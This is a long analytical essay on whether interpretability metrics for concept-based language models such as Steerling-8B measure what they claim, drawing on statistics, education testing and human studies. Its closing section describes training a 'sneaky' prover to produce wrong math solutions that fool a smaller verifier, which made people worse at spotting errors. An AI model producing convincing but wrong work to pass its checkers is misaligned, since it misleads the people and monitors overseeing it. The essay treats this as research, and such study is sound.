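A rough calculation accounts for the extra 13 points. In either half, about 32 percent of the variables reach the threshold by luck. About 5 percent (0.32 × 0.32 × ½), or about 500 variables, reach it in both halves with the same sign. In the held-out half, each of these favours the right label by about 0.015 standard deviations on average. Together they favour it by about 7.6, while their random variation is √500, or about 22. A normally distributed total with that average and spread has the right sign about 63 percent of the time.

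Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. If a result on the training data is close to the held-out result, the program returns only the training result. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with some noise added. The analyst can ask a very large number of questions this way, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

They also prove a simpler bound. If earlier decisions passed on $k$ bits of information about the held-out data, the risk of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most $2^k$. For a score between 0 and 1, averaged over $n$ independent examples, the chance of an error larger than $\tau$ is then at most

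$$2^k \times 2e^{-2\tau^2 n}$$

Guide Labs tested seven design choices for Steerling-8B on small models, with two options for each. If each choice passed on one bit of information, $k$ is 7 and $2^k$ is 128. With 10,000 examples, the chance of an error above 0.05 would still be negligible, about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Guide Labs also checked its transparency metrics every 50 billion tokens and later changed the training recipe in response, so the true $k$ is probably higher. But if the held-out set is large enough, reusing it this way should be a minor problem.

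New text from the same source would also fix it, but if the metric rewards the wrong thing, testers need a different test.

### Exams that nobody taught to

American schools have had a similar problem for decades. States judge schools by their students' scores on state exams, which gives teachers a reason to prepare students for those particular exams. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* calls the result test score inflation, where gains on a high-stakes exam outpace gains on a low-stakes one. The usual low-stakes exam is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of students in each state and has few consequences for their schools.

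Education researcher Daniel Koretz made early comparisons of this kind. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) presented preliminary findings about third graders in a large urban district. The researchers gave students tests similar to the ones their schools used, and Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) reports wide gaps between the two sets of scores. In Kentucky, fourth graders' reading scores on the state exam rose sharply from 1992 to 1994, while their NAEP scores fell slightly. Koretz later told Education Week (2008) that this showed the state gains were "bogus".

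Most cases are less dramatic. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that from 2009 to 2024, state scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. If a state kept the same exam for ten years, the gap would reach 0.25 standard deviations, enough to make an average student look like one at the 60th percentile.

A gap of this size doesn't prove that teachers taught to the test. The two exams cover somewhat different material, and students may really have improved more on the state's material. NAEP is also noisy, since only about half of the variation in its two-year trends reflects true differences. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, therefore consider the simple comparison useful only when the disparity is very large. A more sensitive but more difficult method, they write, is to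 identify which skills improved and compare them with the conclusions people draw from the score. Researchers funded by IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, planned to build audit questions into the exam so that officials could identify individual schools with inflated scores.

Developers could similarly have people assign concept labels to a small random share of the held-out passages and track the model's agreement with those labels throughout training. If the concept loss kept improving on the annotator's labels while agreement with people stalled, the difference would be a form of score inflation.

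An inflated score can still be informative. In some cases, reardon and colleagues could estimate a state's true NAEP trend more accurately by adjusting its state exam results than by using the noisy NAEP results. They could do this because they knew roughly how large the inflation was, which they could learn only by having results from both exams.

### The steering failure

Late in Steerling-8B's pretraining, most of its metrics looked healthy. Three of the four transparency metrics had changed only modestly, the language modelling loss was steady or falling, and several capability scores were near their peaks. But the independence loss was rising, two capability scores had been falling since about the midpoint, and the model was weak at mathematics and code. When Guide Labs tried to steer a late checkpoint, it didn't respond reliably.

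To steer the model toward a concept, Guide Labs scales the concept's embedding to a length of 1 and adds a multiple of it, γ, to the hidden state at every masked token. It does this in every layer from a chosen one onward. Some embeddings affect the logits more than others, so the company calibrates γ for each concept:

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\text{peak}}$$

The peak is the most that one unit of the embedding's direction adds to any token's logit, and τ is a target shared by all concepts. If the direction for "academic publishers" adds at most 0.5 logits per unit and the target is 10, γ is 20.

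This is a harder test than editing a concept at the output layer, where the effect follows from arithmetic. The injection happens earlier, so the remaining layers and the concept module have to process it, and the design does not guarantee that they will do so sensibly.

For the test, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, with 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept, and again from 0 to 2 for the quality of the writing. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low:

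$$\text{combined} = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{quality}}}$$

Guide Labs compared steering with doing nothing and with prompting, which meant putting the concept's label and description at the start of the prompt.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

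Steered text expressed the concepts more strongly than prompted text, but it was worse written and had a lower combined score. Guide Labs calls the loss of quality substantial, but steering lowered quality by only 12 percent compared with no steering. Most of the quality gap between steering and prompting comes from prompting, which raised quality well above the unsteered level, perhaps because a description gave the model something definite to write about.

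The combined score is also generous, because it averages each score over samples before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose half of the continuations score 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half score 0 and 2. Both averages are 1, so the combined score is 1, although every continuation scored 0 on one measure. When Guide Labs calculated the harmonic mean for each sample and then averaged the results, steering scored 0.843.

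More seriously, activations for about a third of the concepts stayed near zero at every injection strength. If that figure comes from the same 72 concepts, the true share could plausibly be between 22 and 44 percent.

An earlier evaluation shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, a post on Guide Labs' website, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering scored 0.783 for concept, 1.371 for quality and 0.997 combined, against 0.029 combined without steering. Nguyen concluded that concept adherence and text quality both remained high, but the post had no prompting baseline. A combined score of about 1 looks much less impressive next to a baseline that scored 1.156, though the scores aren't directly comparable because the two evaluations used different prompts.

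### Why good metrics missed it

According to Guide Labs, the model had never encountered an injected concept in pretraining, so it had no way to respond to one. This violates the company's own validity condition, which requires training to prepare a model for the interventions people will use on it.

This could happen because a concept's detector is separate from its embedding. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, and the detector for "academic publishers" depends only on the first. The concept's embedding is (0, 2), which raises the logit of "ISBN" through the second entry. Adding any multiple of (0, 1) to the hidden state then cannot activate the concept, because the detector's input stays the same.

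In the real model, the two directions probably overlap somewhat. In a passage about publishing, the hidden state has to activate the detector and also predict words like "ISBN". The model has fewer passages to learn this overlap from when a concept is rare, which is consistent with Guide Labs' finding that steering failed on less frequent concepts.

An injection that fails to activate its concept could still affect the output, because the injected numbers stay in the hidden state and reach the output layer as part of the residual. The model could then write about publishing while its explanation listed "academic publishers" as inactive.

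The earlier scores can still be accurate. The two-entry concept above could detect publishing perfectly and promote exactly the right words, so it would do well on concept loss and alignment. Separation and concept contribution also don't depend on how the detector responds to injections. Guide Labs describes each metric as testing a necessary condition for the design to work, and a model can meet several of these conditions and still fail another. But someone who took four good scores as evidence that they could control the model through any named concept would have been wrong about roughly one concept in three.

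The steering test revealed a fault that the other metrics had not, even though it used the same judge as the alignment score and many of the same labels. This was probably because it measured something different. A second judge for the alignment score would not have revealed the fault, since that score never involves activating a concept.

### The test becomes an objective

Guide Labs responded by adding steering to mid-training. It used a dataset of about 400 million tokens, each with its own concept labels. It made four short passes over this dataset near the start of mid-training, injecting a concept at the tokens that expressed it and minimizing two new losses alongside the language modelling loss. The four passes made up about 1 percent of mid-training tokens.

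The "respond" loss rewards the concept for activating when someone injects it. If $I$ is the set of injected positions and $k_{c,t}$ is the concept's activation at position $t$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{respond}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} \ln k_{c,t}$$

An activation of 0.05 costs about 3.0 and an activation of 0.9 costs about 0.1.

The "express" loss rewards the model for predicting words that are typical of the concept. To find these words, Guide Labs divides a token's frequency in passages with the label by its overall frequency, a ratio called lift. For "ISBN", in the earlier example about publishing, the lift is 100. The tokens with the highest lift form a set $T_c$, and the loss depends on their total probability:

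$$L_{\text{express}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} \ln \sum_{y \in T_c} p_t(y)$$

If these tokens have a combined probability of 20 percent, the loss is about 1.6. At 80 percent, it is about 0.2. Because the loss depends only on the combined probability, a model could bring it to zero by writing "ISBN" every time. The language modelling loss discourages that, which is why Guide Labs kept it.

To measure the effect, Guide Labs ran a short version of mid-training on 10 billion tokens, with and without the steering phases.

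| Model | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short mid-training without steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short mid-training with steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Full mid-training with steering phases | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The new losses target the concept, but they mostly improved quality, which rose by 0.150 while the concept score rose by 0.036. This fits Guide Labs' explanation that injections were unfamiliar, since the model seems to have learned to keep writing well despite them. If it had merely learned to repeat words associated with the label, quality should have fallen. However, there was only one run of each kind.

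The finished model's combined score is lower than that of the short run with steering phases. The full run used a different mix of data and 15 times as many tokens, nearly all of them after the steering phases, so some of the phases' effect may have faded. Steering, at 1.148, is still slightly behind the 1.156 that prompting achieved before mid-training. Guide Labs' comparison of the two checkpoints doesn't include a new prompting score, and a better model might well score higher with prompting too.

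Guide Labs reports that, after the steering phases, the model activates the target concept in a single injection step. This improvement is useful but doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because the respond loss directly rewards that activation and would probably have increased it whatever the original cause was.

The express loss also optimizes something close to what known concept alignment measures, but alignment rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 in mid-training. The concepts may already have promoted most of the high-lift words, or the phases may have been too short to change the embeddings much.

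Guide Labs could test whether steering generalizes by leaving some concepts out of the steering phases and testing only those. It describes its test concepts as a random sample, not as ones it had set aside. It could also test the discovered concepts, which can't have been part of the steering phases because they have no labels. Testers wouldn't need to name these concepts to inject them and check whether they activate.

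A test of behaviour is further removed from the steering losses. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that suppressing some concepts and copying in the activation pattern for "I cannot help with that" reduced the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 80 to 29 percent. This is good evidence that the concept layer controls what the model writes, but weaker evidence that the concepts have the right names, because copying a whole pattern would work equally well with shuffled labels. A model that refused every request would score 0 percent, so interpreting the result also requires a test on harmless prompts.

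### Tests that should fail

Testers can also apply a metric to something that should score badly. If it scores well, the metric isn't measuring what they intended.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for probes. They trained these small classifiers to identify each word's part of speech from the hidden states of the language model ELMo. A probe can do well just by memorizing words. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, it could learn that "walk" is a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

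Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these tags. Grammatical information does not help with this control task. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
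| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one learned the nonsense tags nearly as well as the real ones. The control also changed a conclusion about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on its first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher partly because it made words easier to recognize.

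*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because its control task, predicting random tags, is unlike real language and trivial, since a lookup table could solve it without learning any parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the model had random parameters. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, and subtracting it to compute selectivity can penalize a model for representing words clearly. It seems safer to treat high control accuracy as a warning than to treat selectivity as a corrected score.

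A similar control for Steerling-8B would be to train a model on nonsense concepts. Developers could group words at random, so that one "concept" is present whenever a passage contains "teapot", "Norway" or "subtract". That model could plausibly match Steerling-8B on detection, separation and concept contribution, since none of these depends on whether a concept makes sense. If it did, those three scores could not be evidence that a concept vocabulary is meaningful to people.

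### Random models and random features

Researchers have run stricter versions of this check on sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the hidden states of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of untrained copies with random parameters. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge which marked words in new examples activated the feature.

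In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, so they did carry some information. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models.

Random models probably do well because they still preserve information about the input word. A feature that responds only to the word "cat" is easy to label correctly, but the label describes the input rather than anything the model learned. To check for this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads across tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more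 abstract. In random models, it generally stayed low.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used a trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. One baseline fixed each feature's direction at random, another fixed what activated each feature, and a third let the directions change during training but kept them close to their random starting points.

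The baselines came close to ordinary autoencoders on several standard tests. They scored 0.87 against the autoencoders' 0.90 for how well a label predicts a feature's activity, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from a single feature. They scored slightly higher than the autoencoders, 0.73 against 0.72, for editing facts. In that test, changing features should, for example, make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing what language it says Parisians speak.

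These results are a little less damning than they look, because the third baseline can still learn a lot. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but they can also reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in a hidden state of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The stricter baselines fell further behind on some tests. With fixed random directions, editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. On single-feature detection, however, fixed random directions matched the ordinary autoencoder at 0.70 in one setting, so that test is weak evidence that the directions are meaningful.

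### Concepts that nobody labelled

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders recover known features from artificial hidden states. They made each 100-entry hidden state by adding about 20 features from a set of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

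Nearly all of the recovered features were common ones. The steering failure also affected rare concepts most. Rare concepts contribute little to an average over text, so the average can hide both problems. When all features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9 percent of them, while another explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

On real models, the results are mixed. Korznikov and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Heindrich and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues, as evidence that autoencoder features generalize poorly across tasks. Guide Labs is more optimistic about Steerling-8B's discovered concepts, which it compares with the supervised ones in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026). Coherence scores that the company calculated from the model's representations centred around 0.35 to 0.45 for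 supervised concepts and 0.20 to 0.30 for discovered ones. A language model given each concept's top tokens and label rated both groups similarly for crispness, mostly 7 to 8 out of 10.

The equal ratings suggest that many discovered concepts have a recognizable theme, but not that training without labels finds the concepts people would have asked for. A supervised concept is named before training, and its tokens may fail to match the name. Guide Labs names a discovered concept after looking at its top tokens, so a good match is much easier to get.

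A direct test would be to remove 1,000 of the 33,732 supervised concepts from the labels, train a model, and look for each missing concept among the discovered ones. With 101,196 discovered concepts to choose from, some would match by luck, much as 500 random variables did in Dwork and colleagues' experiment, so the testers would have to pick the best match on one set of passages and score it on another.

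## Human validation studies

Guide Labs tested the names in its concept library on people and uses the result to justify having an LLM judge score the finished model. Mistral had named nearly all the concepts and might have given fluent names to groups of tags that had no idea in common. Guide Labs therefore checked whether people could recognize an idea in the words associated with a concept, and whether the library's name fit those words.

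For each concept, the company ranked words by lift, the measure on which the express loss is based, so that words unusually common in the concept's passages came first. It reduced words to their dictionary forms and dropped very rare ones, which can have a high lift by chance. A list for "academic publishers" might contain "ISBN", "imprint" and "paperback".

### Naming a concept from its words

In phase 1, nine people saw only the word lists for 100 concepts. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognizable concept. This task is harder than approving a name supplied by someone else, and it let people say that a list was noise. The study collected 303 responses, typically three per concept.

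People found a recognizable concept (a rating of 4 or 5) in 55 percent of responses, gave a borderline 3 in 27 percent, and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17 percent. Agreement was moderate, with about 43 percent of the variation in ratings coming from differences between concepts and the rest from people rating the same list differently.

The 55 percent isn't an estimate for the whole library, because the sample had ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from all the others combined. Science makes up 38 percent of the library but only 10 percent of the sample. If people recognized a concept in 40 percent of responses about science and 57 percent of the others, the rate would be 55 percent for the sample but about 50 percent for the library.

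### Blind ratings of the names

In phase 2, eight people rated how well different names fitted the same kind of word list, again from 1 to 5. Each list came with five candidates: the library's name, two names that other people had written in phase 1, and two distractors. One distractor was the name of a nearby concept in the library's subject classification, and the other was that of a different concept with a similar embedding, and so a similar meaning. If there was no second human name, a deliberately generic filler was used instead.

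| Candidate | Average fit | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Library name, written by Mistral | 3.98 | 205 |
| Name written by a person | 3.50 | 402 |
| Distractor with a similar embedding | 2.72 | 205 |
| Distractor from a nearby subject | 2.08 | 205 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

The raters didn't know who had written each name, saw the candidates in random order and never rated a name of their own. The distractors are the best part of the design because, without them, an average of 3.98 could mean that people accept any sensible phrase. The distractors are also names from the same library, so the correct names can't have scored higher merely by sounding more polished.

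More polished wording might have helped the library's names against the human ones. Mistral also named each concept from a group of tags, while people had only the words. On the other hand, people wrote names for the same lists that the raters used, which may have favored the human names. The result is good evidence that people find Mistral's names acceptable, but weaker evidence that Mistral is better than people at naming.

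The 1,025 ratings cover only 34 concepts, and 20 of those account for 160 of the 205 sets of candidates. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and concepts, the odds of a higher rating were 2.4 times as high for library names as for human ones (95 percent interval 1.2 to 4.0). Guide Labs doesn't explain how it chose the 34 concepts from the original 100. The choice could matter, because library names fitted better when people in phase 1 had found the words more coherent (a correlation of 0.46).

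Guide Labs treats this correlation as reassuring. If Mistral had been inventing plausible names regardless of the evidence, its advantage over human names shouldn't have depended on how coherent the words were. The advantage was 0.22 points for the least coherent lists and just over 0.5 for the rest.

The company acknowledges that the study validates its naming method, not every individual concept. Some word lists were ambiguous, some concepts needed expertise that the raters may have lacked, and nobody compared the names with full documents. The company says that users may still need to audit particular subjects or concepts. That seems especially true of the eight labels relevant to alignment, since a simple random sample of 100 concepts from the library would have only about a 2 percent chance of including any of them.

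### The validation chain

Guide Labs uses what it calls a validation chain to connect the study to its alignment metric. It reasons that because people recognize the ideas in the word evidence and endorse the library's names for them, an LLM judge can score how well the model's concepts match their names.

The first link holds for many concepts but not all. If 17 percent of the library's word lists were noise, that would be about 5,700 concepts. An LLM judge could still rate such a concept well if it detected a connection that people don't.

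The second link is stronger, and it can catch some mistakes that Mistral would repeat as a judge. Suppose the pipeline had filed most passages about moral hazard under "ethics". The word list would then include "insurer" and "premium", and people would probably notice that the name didn't fit. But a good word list doesn't show that the labels are on the right passages. The list for "dessert" could look perfect even if the annotator missed half of the passages about desserts.

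The third link changes both the rater and the evidence. People in the study rated names against words from the training corpus, whereas the alignment metric uses Mistral to rate names against the tokens that a concept promotes in the model. The study's word lists would have been the same if the company had never trained Steerling-8B, so the study doesn't measure the model. The raters never saw where a concept was active, and nobody asked them to predict what the model would write.

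The company could test this link by having people and Mistral rate the same token lists, with some wrong names mixed in. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) made a similar comparison for its own interpretability measure. Fifteen people gave 400 judgements using a rubric similar to the model's, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.497.

A correlation of 0.5 is better than it may look, because people also disagree with each other. If single ratings were as reliable there as in phase 1 of the Atlas study, even a perfect judge would correlate with them at only about √0.43, or 0.66. Still, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 can be wrong about many individual concepts.

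Other researchers have shown people examples of what a model groups together. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people saw sets of five images, four of which represented one concept, and looked for the intruder. They also named concepts, or wrote "no pattern" if they didn't see one. Guide Labs could run a similar test with four passages that strongly activate "academic publishers" and one that doesn't. Guessing would find the intruder 20 percent of the time.

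Controls also vary in difficulty. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) asked people whether a specific concept was an example of a broader one, and used randomly chosen names as a control. Rejecting "teapot" as an example of "dog" is easy, so the nearby names in the Atlas study are a harder control.

### Predicting a model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) directly tested whether 1,150 participants could learn to predict a model's answers. Participants saw images with the model's answers, and most also saw heatmaps of the regions that supposedly mattered. They then predicted the model's answers on new images without heatmaps, so an explanation couldn't help just by giving the answer away. Each person completed three rounds of five examples and seven predictions.

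The researchers measured usefulness as a ratio:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after learning with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after learning without them})}$$

One model told huskies from wolves by looking at the background. In the last round, people who had learned with the best kind of heatmap predicted its answers correctly 84.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for people who had learned without one, a ratio of 1.34. For a model that classified leaves, the best methods reached an overall ratio of 1.13. For a model that often confused two species of fox, none of the six methods helped.

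Colin and colleagues also calculated a common faithfulness metric, which works like comprehensiveness but removes parts of an image instead of words. It didn't predict which heatmaps would help people. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, and some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. A developer who selected explanations by that metric could have ended up with less helpful ones, even without training on it.

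The number of concepts also limits what people can do with an explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed 125 people photographs of scenes. One group saw example images, and the others marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present. An explanation then turned the marks into scores for four possible answers, and the answer with the highest score was the predicted output of the model.

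| Explanation | Present concepts that people recognized | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images only | n/a | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The researchers used only images for which marking the concepts correctly would have given the right prediction. Someone who recognized every concept would therefore have scored 100 percent, and errors came from differences between the concepts people marked and those the explanation counted as present. People did barely better with concepts than with examples, and took longer. When they chose how many concepts an explanation should use, 82 percent wanted 8, 16 or 32 and 6 percent wanted 64.

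Steerling-8B can list up to 160 concepts for one logit, though readers don't have to mark each one as present or absent. If people read only the top ten concepts, a test of whether they understand the model should show them only those ten.

### Working with a model

How well people predict a model's output can also be a poor guide to how they will use it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of explaining a simulated system's judgments about whether a plate of food had more than a certain share of fat. One showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the system had supposedly recognized. The system was right 75 percent of the time.

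In one experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answers. They were right 64 percent of the time whether the explanation showed similar plates or listed ingredients, and 62 percent of them preferred the similar plates. In another, 102 people decided for themselves whether a plate had too much fat, most of them with the system's help. Of those who saw both kinds of explanation, 63 percent preferred the ingredients.

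That preference didn't help them catch mistakes. When the system was wrong, people who saw similar plates got the right answer 63 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those who saw ingredients. In the prediction task, accuracy had not differed between the two explanations.

Overall accuracy was 46 percent without the system, 68 percent with its recommendations, and 74 percent with recommendations and explanations. Explanations helped people use the system better, but people could have done about as well by accepting every recommendation.

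Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort, because people have to study a system's explanations to predict what it will do but can ignore them when making a decision. In a smaller study that supports this, 11 people thought aloud as they made decisions, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task.

### Concept bottlenecks in use

Koh and colleagues tested corrections to a concept bottleneck model using values from existing records rather than from people using the model. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the corrections, including 12 dermatology specialists and trainees.

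The specialists each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right on 70 percent of them. Seven of the 12 specialists changed concept values, but only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Those who made changes were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for those who made none. The corrections often made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis, which suggests that the model weighted the concepts differently from the specialists.

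On images where specialists changed a concept, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 66 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent on the other images. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helped specialists adjust their trust to the model's accuracy. But specialists may have changed concepts when they already disagreed with the model.

The researchers also had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the model's concepts improved their play slightly. Being able to change the concepts increased agreement with the model but didn't significantly improve accuracy. Each group had only 13 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

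In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 705 people. Participants either judged whether emails were fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and each participant saw eight items the model got right and two it got wrong.

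| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted answer | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from seeing the model's answer. Adding concepts raised accuracy by another two to four points, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Concepts did help people resist the model's wrong answers about emails. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the model's answer.

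About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding these people raised accuracy on sparrows to 86 percent, significantly above the 79 percent for people who saw only the model's answer. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to use the controls may have been more motivated. They doubt that motivation explains the whole gap, because excluding participants who never used the controls made no difference on emails.

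The sparrow test was also close to a best case for concepts, because the researchers chose images in which all six features were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. Steerling-8B's users would work with rougher labels and a much longer list of concepts, many of them less visible than a striped chest.

### Optimizing for people's response times

These studies measured human understanding after developers had finished the model, but a developer could also use such a measurement to choose the model. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) did this with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. They trained 500 trees on each data set, kept the accurate ones and looked for the tree whose answers people could work out fastest.

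For each example $x$, a tree $M$ got the score

$$\text{HIS}(x, M) = \text{max-RT} - \text{mean-RT}(x, M)$$

where mean-RT is people's average response time and max-RT is a cap that excludes outliers. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes them 30 seconds scores 30. After each quiz, a statistical model estimated the scores of the untested trees from their similarity to the tested ones and picked the next tree to try.

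Response times fell over ten rounds of quizzes on both data sets. Seven people took the quizzes about income and nine took those about poisonous mushrooms, too few for the differences to be statistically significant. Practice probably explains only a small part of the change, since one person who took the same quiz ten times got only about two seconds faster.

The search chose a tree with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data, and one that used few features for the income data. In simulations, a tree that was best by one common proxy could rank very badly by another. Measuring the right quantity on a few examples also led to better choices than calculating the wrong one precisely. This is a good argument for small human studies over large automatic ones when it is doubtful that the automatic metric is relevant.

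Response time is a proxy too, since a tree that people quickly misread would get a high score. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because people's answers were more than 85 percent accurate. The optimization was also weak, since choosing one of 500 trees conveys at most nine bits of information about what people find easy.

Cost is the main obstacle to optimizing models more heavily against human measurements. Lage and colleagues first tried recruiting participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. People averaged 31.6 seconds on one tree and 30.9 seconds on a quite different one, and participants varied too much to tell which was easier. A single full search with groups of that size would have cost about $1,000.

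A cheaper option is to optimize an automatic metric that agrees with human judgments. *Clarity* (2026) proposes such a metric for concept bottleneck models and checks it in a study where people judged from the displayed concepts alone whether a model was right. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted this kind of validation before anyone optimized a proxy. But developers who train on the metric should run another human study afterward.

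### Training solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model using an automatic stand-in for human readers, then tested the result on people. They call a model's written solution legible if people can check whether it is correct. This differs from the legibility of the model itself, since a clear proof doesn't have to reflect how the model found the answer.

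Researchers first trained a language model, the prover, solely to answer grade-school math problems correctly. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

The researchers then added a verifier, a much smaller model that estimates whether a solution is correct. In each round, they trained a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including those from earlier rounds. Then they trained the prover in two roles. The helpful role aims for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role aims for incorrect ones that do. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for similar attempts, the reward is

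$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 0.4 above average earns 0.4, and an incorrect one with the same score loses 0.4. Any solution that scores at or below average loses 1, even if it is correct. The sneaky role keeps producing examples of how the verifier can fail, and the next verifier learns from them.

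In the main human test, 75 people judged solutions from different stages of training. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and got no feedback. Excluding four people who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately when they came from later in training. They could check the final helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model, which was much worse at mathematics.

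People took no part in this training, so their improvement is good evidence that making solutions easier for the small model to check also made them easier for people to check. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20 percent of its answers were correct, then trained a new verifier on the results. The verifiers became harder to fool, but people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. This comparison comes from a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed. Its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected them.

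In the same pilot, people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. Training against a verifier can therefore also produce a model that is better at misleading people, which is useful for testing but dangerous if it is released to users.

The results also depended on the verifier's size. When it had about a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The successful runs used verifiers between these extremes, though the researchers can't rule out that the other runs would have succeeded with better settings.

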